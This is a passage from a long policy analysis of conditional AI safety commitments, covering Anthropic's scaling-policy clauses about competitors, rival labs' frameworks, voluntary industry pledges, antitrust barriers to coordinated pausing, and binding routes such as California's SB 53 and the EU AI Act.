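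The second commitment has the same structure as Article 2 of the 1907 Hague Convention, which applied only if every state in the war had joined. A single careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, and the condition must be reassessed whenever another competitor gets close. If four competitors are close, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being safe and able to show it, the chance that the condition holds is about 41 percent.

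Neither of these two commitments requires a delay when at least one competitor is close and has weak safeguards, which is the case the collective-action argument describes. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. According to the version log, Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, which was already true. A competitor deciding whether to slow down gains little from knowing that Anthropic is free to do the same.

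Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It has no right to inspect other companies, so it depends on them to demonstrate their safety. A careful but secretive competitor may therefore not trigger Anthropic's duty to delay. Anthropic has no such duty under the appendix when it is in doubt about competitors, whereas under version 2.2 it applied stronger safeguards when it was in doubt about a model's danger.

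One recommendation would give competitors a reason to join a common regime. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by credible, industry-wide rules would not need to guard their model weights against each other. Each company that joined could therefore reduce the others' security costs. But the saving would be small if the strongest attackers are states outside the regime.

### What counts as highly capable

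Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI systems are doing the research. Observed or expected progress must be twice as fast as the company would otherwise predict, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to the work, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

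This requires much more than making researchers more productive. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. But even a fourfold gain might not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power and the results still need checking.

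The July revision also excluded the case where AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower if AI weren't doing much of the research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, since the trend might continue. This is a reasonable way to define runaway self-improvement. But with this definition as their trigger, the first two commitments could remain inactive while AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, as long as those systems can't replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost.

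### Who decides, and who can change the promise

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it. The officer and the chief executive approve the Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems such as its own create a high risk, it may still argue that its particular models add little to the danger from everyone else's. Stricter rules apply when this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, must both approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to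 encourage regulation.

These rules make it harder for one executive to use competition as an excuse, but the decision stays inside the company. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

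Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. The three commitments kept their wording, but their meaning changed because Anthropic twice revised the threshold at which a model counts as highly capable. In February, the threshold had been the ability to compress two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one.

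If a competitor spent four months raising its safeguards to the standard that Anthropic has promised to match, Anthropic could change the promise the day before the competitor finished. Members of the National Popular Vote compact can also leave, but not during the six months when the other members rely on them most.

### What the critics say

The collective-action argument holds in the two-developer game, where A gets 0 if it slows down alone. But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose four developers each create an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, or about 4 percent in total. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total to about 3 percent. If the public would accept no more than 2 percent, two developers have to stop, but the argument gives none of them a reason to stop.

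Williams and Freund object that a pause under the old policy would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments or competitors to act. They say a report in which the company admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it has. And they worry that other companies will cite the change as a reason to weaken their policies without publishing more about their risks.

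Their overall view is still fairly positive. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, since the exception would have let it continue by arguing that its own models added little risk. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. It is unclear, though, whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the plans that don't depend on what competitors do.

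The damage to trust is harder to repair. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Such reliance would count against a state that wanted to withdraw a unilateral declaration. Even with no court involved, a company has a similar problem if it wants competitors to rely on its next conditional promise, because they have seen it revise the last one.

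### A forecast about pausing

In the appendix, Anthropic would delay if its competitors were safe, whereas in the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, it expected to slow down or pause if they verifiably did the same. If every competitor stopped training tomorrow but could not show that its existing models were safe, the essay's condition might be met, but the appendix's would not be.

The essay's second condition is that systems for checking a pause already exist. Anthropic wants them to show that developers around the world have stopped and that nobody is secretly using the pause to get ahead. The company cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that countries can build such systems, but notes that the infrastructure and trust behind them took decades to develop.

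"We expect that we would" is a forecast, so Anthropic would not break a promise if the conditions were met and it kept training. The sentence also does not specify whether the company would slow down or stop, by how much, or for how long.

Anthropic thinks that a pause agreed by several companies would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Its own conditional statement gives only part of the trigger, and doesn't name the developers at or near the frontier, give an end date or say who would adjudicate. These omissions aren't surprising, because the essay argued for building the means to pause, but a competitor could not safely stop work in reliance on the statement.

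The firmer commitments in the essay concern preparation and do not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said its research institute would help build the systems needed to verify a slowdown. It would also organise discussions with governments, researchers and other AI companies in the following months and publish the results.

The company also considered pausing alone, which it could do immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company was in front. That is probably true of a long pause, but a short one, with a date for resuming and a public request for others to join, would set the company back less and might show whether anyone was willing to follow.

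### Helping a rival, or lowering safeguards because of one

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The term means, roughly, AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to later agreements but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

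OpenAI has promised to give way to a rival that is ahead, and this promise doesn't depend on the rival accepting any duty. In principle it fits well with Anthropic's first commitment. If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would slow down to make its model safe, and OpenAI would help instead of using the time to catch up. In practice OpenAI would have to agree that Anthropic was both ahead and sufficiently careful, and each company has a commercial reason to rate its own chances and safety work more highly than the other's.

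OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said they may limit their safety measures if rivals do not take similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no comparable limits on how far it could fall short of them.

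A clause that raises safeguards if rivals join and a clause that lowers them if rivals don't can lead to the same result once everyone knows what the rivals are doing. While that is uncertain, a company with a lowering clause keeps its strong safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival lacks them, whereas a company with a raising clause keeps weaker ones until it has confirmed that its rivals are safe. Williams and Freund describe the new version of Anthropic's policy as a move from a lowering clause to a raising clause.

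The choice also determines which developer loses out while A is finding out what B is doing. If the payoffs in the two-developer game are monthly and this takes three months, a developer that slows down alone gets 0 a month instead of 1 and loses 3 in total. That developer is A if A has a lowering clause and B is racing, and B if A has a raising clause and B decides to slow down.

B might still accept that loss. In a twelve-month pause, nine months would remain after A's check, and B would gain 2 in each of them if A joined. Slowing down first is worthwhile if B thinks A is at least 17 percent likely to follow, assuming B can resume racing if A doesn't. The figure would be much higher if three months' delay left B permanently behind. If B has several rivals, its restraint might also achieve nothing under a clause like Anthropic's, which requires all of them to be safe.

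A drafter who wants safeguards to stay in place during the uncertainty should prefer a lowering clause with limits like OpenAI's. Such a clause is weak if the company can invoke it because of rumours about a rival, so requiring the company to confirm the facts matters more than having it promise to announce the change.

### The employees' letter and the evaluator pledges

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by AI company employees about the difficulty of slowing down alone, doesn't bind their employers. But it gives executives who want to propose a coordinated slowdown less reason to fear opposition from their own researchers.

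In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised that his company would match that commitment.

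The order of events resembles that of the nuclear cuts of 1991, when an unconditional American step drew a Soviet response. Something similar had happened after Anthropic introduced its scaling policy in 2023. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In each case, the first company asked its rivals to take on a fairly light burden. Admitting evaluators may be awkward and expose secrets, but a company can do it without slowing the training of its next model. The success of the first step is therefore weak evidence that an unconditional slowdown would attract followers.

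Evaluators could still make the later steps easier. Anthropic's appendix depends on strong evidence about competitors, which evaluators with similar access to several companies could provide. They would need to see training plans and computing records as well as finished models, because an evaluator who can only test a model before its release would not notice a secret training run. They would also need to be free to tell other companies whether a condition had been met.

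The pledges to admit evaluators are also easier to judge than most of the promises above. Outsiders can ask each company who its evaluators are, when they started, what they may inspect and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. A company that has only said it will admit evaluators has not yet carried out the pledge.

### Comparing the promises

| Promise | Duty | Trigger | Judge | Who can change it |
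|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: when it leads** | Substantial: delay until the risk is contained | Weak: no definition of a significant lead | Anthropic | Its board, without notice |
| **Anthropic: when competitors are safe** | Substantial: delay until it matches them | Weak: one careless competitor defeats it | Anthropic | Its board, without notice |
| **Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere** | Modest: a significant effort | Fairly clear: one competitor, at a similar cost | Anthropic | Its board, without notice |
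| **Anthropic: the June essay** | None: a forecast | Incomplete: no named developers | Nobody named | Anthropic, by changing its mind |
| **OpenAI: the 2018 charter** | Large but vague: help the rival | Partly defined: even odds within two years | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **OpenAI: the 2025 framework** | None: permission to lower safeguards, with limits | Fairly clear: a confirmed case of weaker protection | OpenAI | OpenAI |
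| **Google DeepMind: the 2025 framework** | None: permission not to adopt the measures | Vague: what others in the field do | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| **The evaluator pledges** | Concrete: admit outside evaluators | None for Anthropic, which acted first | Outsiders can check | Each company |

Even the promises with a substantial duty leave the rival to move first and the promising company to decide whether the move was good enough. A stronger version would make acceptance the trigger, as a treaty does. The companies would need legal advice on antitrust before agreeing to it, but the text itself could be short:

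1. "This commitment takes effect on 1 April if every developer listed in the annex has accepted it in writing by 1 March."
2. "For six months from that date, no listed developer shall start a training run larger than the limit in the annex."
3. "An evaluator appointed by all listed developers shall certify the acceptances and inspect each developer's computing records every month."
4. "A developer may withdraw its acceptance until 1 March. After that date, no developer may change or leave this commitment before the six months end, unless the evaluator finds that another has broken it."

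The list in the annex is the hardest part to write. A short list is easier to complete, but the developers on it must be able to tolerate six months of unrestricted work by everyone left off.

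## Why AI safety pledges have mostly stayed unbinding, and what can bind them

Groups of AI companies have made three prominent safety pledges since 2023, each alongside a government. Because the companies signed together, none had to fear being the only one to commit. But no pledge set up a court to enforce it or a penalty for breaking it, and antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to anything stronger among themselves.

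### Three pledges made alongside governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The other four commitments covered outside reports of security flaws, labels for AI-generated content, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, which they intended to keep until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

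*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, giving credit only for what each had disclosed. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies got zero. A zero means that rivals had no public evidence that the company was keeping its promise, though it may have guarded its weights well without disclosing how.

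At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. This group was more international, including Zhipu AI from China and Samsung from South Korea. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but again there was no penalty for breaking these promises.

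In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks they found against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already present across them would have scored 52 percent. Most of the companies did not specify what capability would make them pause development, although this was a central part of what they had promised in Seoul. The scores measure the quality of the documents, not whether companies follow them.

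On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four duties. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could comply while meeting very different standards.

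The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The duties don't depend on what rivals do, since the companies said they were committed to them whether or not the law required it. The accord is two months old, so little could be learned yet from a study like that of Wang and colleagues.

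### Testing the explanations

International law doesn't bind companies directly, which is one explanation for the weakness of these pledges, but competitors can make a safety pledge enforceable by contract, without a treaty. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a factory safety accord with two global union federations, which could take a brand to binding arbitration. The federations did so twice in 2016, and one brand settled for $2.3 million.

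An earlier version of the Bangladesh accord, from 2012, was conditional. It was to start once four companies had signed, but only two had done so by the time the building fell.

A much better explanation is that no one can sue to enforce the pledges. The clothing brands made their promise to the unions, which had members in the factories and wanted it enforced, whereas the AI companies made theirs to the public. Under ordinary contract law, someone can usually enforce a promise only if they gave something in return for it or reasonably relied on it, and a member of the public would struggle to show either. Trump signed the 2026 accord alongside the companies, but its published terms give the government nothing to enforce.

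A third explanation is that companies can rewrite their promises. This fits companies' own policies, as Anthropic's repeated revisions show. It fits the joint pledges less well, because a signatory could escape the Seoul text without amending it, by not publishing a framework.

That failure also shows that vague wording only partly explains why the pledges don't bind. The duty to publish a framework by February 2025 was clear. The twenty signatories produced twelve frameworks, which suggests that several companies broke it, and nothing happened to them. Vagueness does help a company deny a breach. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a short safety document until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and nobody had the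 authority to decide who was right.

Companies may keep their pledges weak because rivals aren't bound, but that doesn't explain why the duties they did accept are unenforceable. Anthropic gave unbound rivals as its main reason for splitting its policy into plans and recommendations, and the same concern probably explains why the joint pledges cover testing and audits instead of a slower pace. But most of the leading American developers signed the 2026 accord on the same day. Each could have made its audit duty enforceable on condition that the other five did too, and the only absent rivals that put them at a disadvantage were developers abroad.

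The US federal government has also resisted limits. A draft executive order of May 2026 proposed a 90-day window for government review of powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing after industry pushback and that the final order allows 30 days. But California and the European Union have passed binding rules for the same companies, so this explanation doesn't hold for every government.

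A simpler explanation, suggested by the executive order, is that many companies don't want to be bound. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, doubt that developers would sign a legally binding agreement to pause even if the law allowed it. The clothing brands signed their binding agreement within weeks of a disaster, under heavy pressure from the public and from a partner that demanded enforcement. The AI companies have faced much less pressure of either kind.

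### The case for keeping pledges voluntary for now

The best argument for a voluntary pledge is that nobody yet knows what to require. Anthropic's tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so a statute based on such tests in 2023 would have made guesses legally binding. Alaga and Schuett note that public expectations can change faster than a contract or a law, and that a voluntary system can respond when models turn out to be more or less dangerous than expected.

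They still prefer every binding version of their scheme to the voluntary one. Without a common test, a developer can choose evaluations that its model will pass, and even one developer that stays out may cause severe harm.

Uncertainty is also a good reason to leave danger thresholds and test methods in an annex that experts can revise, but companies should still have to run the tests, disclose the results and admit auditors, since those duties make sense whatever the tests find. It may be impossible to write good thresholds until companies disclose more, so waiting for better knowledge while disclosure stays optional could take a very long time.

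### Why a pause between rivals may break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without hearing the justification. As Felstead explains, rivals that pause together are agreeing to hold back new products, so a court could see the pause as a limit on output.

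Developers would argue for the rule of reason instead. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience of, or in an industry whose product couldn't exist without some restraint on competition. Sports leagues are the usual example of such an industry, because teams have to agree on the rules of the game. The courts' lack of experience is the more promising argument for AI, since no court has ruled on a pause like this.

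Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good for buyers. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a safety defence in an AI case, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. That seems plausible, but a company's lawyers would still have to advise it on the chance of losing.

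Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their loss, and they can collect all of it from any one of the conspirators. If a six-month pause cost customers $1 billion, a single developer could owe $3 billion. Even if federal officials approved of the pause, they couldn't stop private plaintiffs or a state attorney general from suing. In the two-developer game, each developer's payoff is 2 higher when both slow down than when both race, so a one-in-ten chance of a judgment that lowers its payoff by 20 would cancel the gain.

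A better-designed pause carries more antitrust risk. A Section 1 case requires an agreement, and a company that pauses on its own hasn't made one. Once it signs a commitment, the plaintiff has proof of the agreement and its terms. Notifying rivals of a failed test reveals information about an unreleased product. Verification exposes each company's computing records and schedules, and penalties stop a company that changes its mind from competing again. Felstead calls this the real quagmire, because these same features make a pause work. Antitrust law therefore favours statements like Anthropic's of June 2026, which mention rivals but bind nobody.

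Making a commitment conditional on competitors joining can create an antitrust problem, because the text states that each company will act only if the others do, and a court could treat that as evidence of an agreement among them. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to restrict what they sold to warehouse clubs. Each maker was willing to do so only if its competitors did the same. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that this was evidence of an agreement among the toy makers themselves, although each had dealt separately with the retailer.

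A company can face antitrust enforcement over an offer that no competitor accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors that the company would stop fighting for market share and raise prices if its only rival left Valassis's customers alone. The FTC called this an invitation to collude. A public offer to pause dangerous research is very different, and an enforcer might well see no harm in it, but a lawyer reviewing a conditional pledge would know the case.

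### What the antitrust agencies have done

The FTC and the Department of Justice issued general guidelines for companies working with competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Comments closed on 24 April, and the agencies gave no sign of whether or when new guidance would follow, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what it should cover. No new guidelines appear to have come out by late November.

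Reissuing the old guidelines would not have protected a pause. Their "safety zone", described in Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market. A pause that left out most of the market would have little effect on the race. The safety zone also excluded agreements that are illegal per se.

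The question became political in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Senators had already sought to put an exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies wanted protection from smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some smaller technology firms raised similar doubts (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

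The Department of Justice was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but nobody had asked for one (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). He was considering whether to update a 2014 statement that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

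An updated cybersecurity statement would help with only part of the problem. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the 2014 statement concerned technical information such as the signs of an attack. Reports of model flaws or attempted misuse are similar. Release dates, training budgets and the pace of research are much closer to what antitrust law protects, and companies agreeing to a slowdown would be agreeing on those things.

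Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies could weigh competition against safety, they would soon weigh it against other political goals too. These are good reasons to keep an exemption narrow, but developers still need guidance on which agreements they may sign.

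Several panel members suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. This suits a conditional commitment because the companies can submit the finished text before it binds any of them. They could also make a favourable letter one of the conditions for the commitment to take effect. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, although a court might find it persuasive.

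Congress could give stronger protection against antitrust liability. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes amending a statute that guarantees joint research is judged under the rule of reason and, for qualifying projects, limits damages to the actual loss. The statute now excludes agreements that restrict output, but an amendment could cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

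A pause that includes companies selling in the European Union would also have to comply with the EU's own ban on anticompetitive agreements, which carries fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. An American letter or statute would not protect companies from that ban.

### Separate contracts with a common auditor

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ in who makes it happen. In each version, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other developers would pause too. During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research.

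| | Who monitors | What a breach costs | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer | Low |
| **Pausing agreement** | The developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together | High; possibly illegal per se |
| **Mutual auditor** | The auditor | What each contract provides | The auditor | Lower, but still serious |
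| **Required pausing** | A regulator | What the law provides | The regulator | None |

The mutual auditor is the most interesting version for companies acting together without a new law. Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which tests everyone's models. If a model fails, the auditor tells every developer it works with, and the contracts oblige them all to pause. No developer has to show its records to a rival, and the auditor, which has no product of its own to sell, decides when work can resume.

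Felstead thinks an independent auditor applying objective tests would give developers a respectable argument that their agreement should be judged under antitrust law's rule of reason. But a failed test at one firm would still reduce another firm's output. The Toys "R" Us case increases the legal risk if each contract starts only once the others have signed, since the toy makers in that case also had separate contracts. Dropping that condition would reduce the risk, but developers would again fear being bound alone.

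The contracts would also need a usable remedy. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from a secret training run is very hard to estimate. A court won't enforce the contract at all if it finds that the pause broke antitrust law. An auditor's right to announce a breach publicly may therefore be more useful than a right to claim money.

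Setting the danger threshold is harder still. Alaga and Schuett want it high enough that pauses are rare and low enough to catch every dangerous model, but they don't specify a level. They also suggest a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, such as a more demanding and more varied set of tests. Otherwise, a developer might adjust its model just enough to pass the test it had failed.

### The law against deception

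The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers in a way that matters to their choices. If a developer advertises that an outside evaluator tests every model, and no evaluator does, the commission may have a case even without a statute on AI. State attorneys general have similar powers.

The first violation normally brings an order and no fine. Breaking the order can cost a little over $53,000 per violation, so the total can be large when a company has many users. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

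This law can apply to a conditional promise only if the promise is dishonest when it is made. A company deceives people if it says "we will pause if our rivals do" while planning to carry on regardless, but probably not if it means it and later changes its mind, particularly if it announces the change. Saying "we expect that we would" reduces the company's legal risk further. The commission would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about privacy than for one about the pace of research.

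### California's law on published frameworks

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own safety framework. Since January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations has had to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. It must also report serious safety incidents and must not retaliate against employees who reveal certain dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers.

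SB 53 supplies the enforcer that the White House and Seoul pledges lacked, but it lets each company choose most of the wording of its commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI, which had written the framework, replied that it had read it correctly and that the safeguards applied only to models that also had a certain degree of autonomy.

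A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rival relying on the old text may therefore learn of the change after it has taken effect.

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from including a condition about competitors in its framework. A developer could write that it will limit its training runs for six months if two named rivals publish the same clause by 1 March, and that it won't change the clause before the six months end. If it changed the clause early, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to comply with its own framework. Nobody has tested this, and matching clauses in three companies' frameworks could look like an agreement under the Sherman Act. Companies may also keep such promises out of their compliance frameworks. Anthropic published a separate one for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy,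 which contains its commitments about competitors, as a voluntary document.

Congress might override the state law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

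### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission enforces them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

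A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still meet the law's requirements and show the Commission how it does so by other means. Refusing to sign the code doesn't free a company from its legal duty, which solves a problem that the White House and Seoul pledges left open.

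The European rules contain no reciprocity condition and have less need of one, because they apply to any developer that supplies its model in the EU, whether it is American, Chinese or French. None of these developers has to wait for the others to agree. The rules don't cover a developer that stays out of the European market, so they can't reassure companies about a rival that sells only outside the EU. They also require companies to manage risk but don't set a common pace of development, so two developers could both comply while racing each other.

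### A statute that waits for other jurisdictions

A legislature can pass a law that takes effect once others have passed theirs. American courts have long accepted the basic idea. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president end the free import of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose duties he found unequal and unreasonable.

Connecticut included a participation threshold in its 2013 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. The law would take effect only once four other states, including a neighbour of Connecticut, had passed similar ones, and only if the northeastern states among them had more than 20 million people in total. Maine also passed a conditional law. Vermont passed one with no condition, and it came into force on 1 July 2016. Connecticut's conditions had still not been met when Congress replaced all the state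 laws with a weaker national rule by the end of that month.

Food companies had little reason to fight a law that might never take effect, but a strong reason to fight once Vermont's did. An AI statute that takes effect only if others join could similarly go unnoticed for years. But it would avoid the antitrust problem, which no contract between companies can do, because, as Felstead points out, developers that pause because the law requires it are not conspiring.

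The bills now before Congress would bind developers whether or not others join. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which registered outside evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's own escape. For that model, this comes close to the required version of coordinated pausing, but it wouldn't automatically stop other developers from working on similar models.

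The outlook for any such law is uncertain. Both parties have members who support compulsory safety frameworks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can it depend on rivals joining? |
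|---|---|---|---|
| **Contracts with a common auditor** | The auditor, through arbitration or the courts | A reasonable estimate of the harm | Yes, but the condition adds to the antitrust risk |
| **Deception law** | The FTC and state attorneys general | Usually an order first, then about $53,000 per violation | Yes, but it catches only misleading promises |
| **California's SB 53** | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if the company writes it into its framework |
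| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No; it binds everyone who supplies the EU market |
| **A statute with a trigger** | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute sets | Yes |

American developers wanting to act before Congress does could combine some of these. Each could draft a contract with the same auditor, and together they could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter on the full set. The contracts would take effect on a fixed date after a favourable letter, but only if every named developer had signed. Each company could then add the duty to its California framework, so that California's attorney general could also enforce it.

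The developers could still face private lawsuits, and the review might take months. But if the department objected, the contracts would never take effect, and the developers would find out before any of them had slowed down.

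## Drafting a conditional agreement between states on frontier AI

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and no legislature can limit training in both. A common limit would require the two governments, and probably others, to agree. As of December 2026, the United States and China are discussing AI, but neither has an obligation to the other to restrain its development.

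### What exists in December 2026

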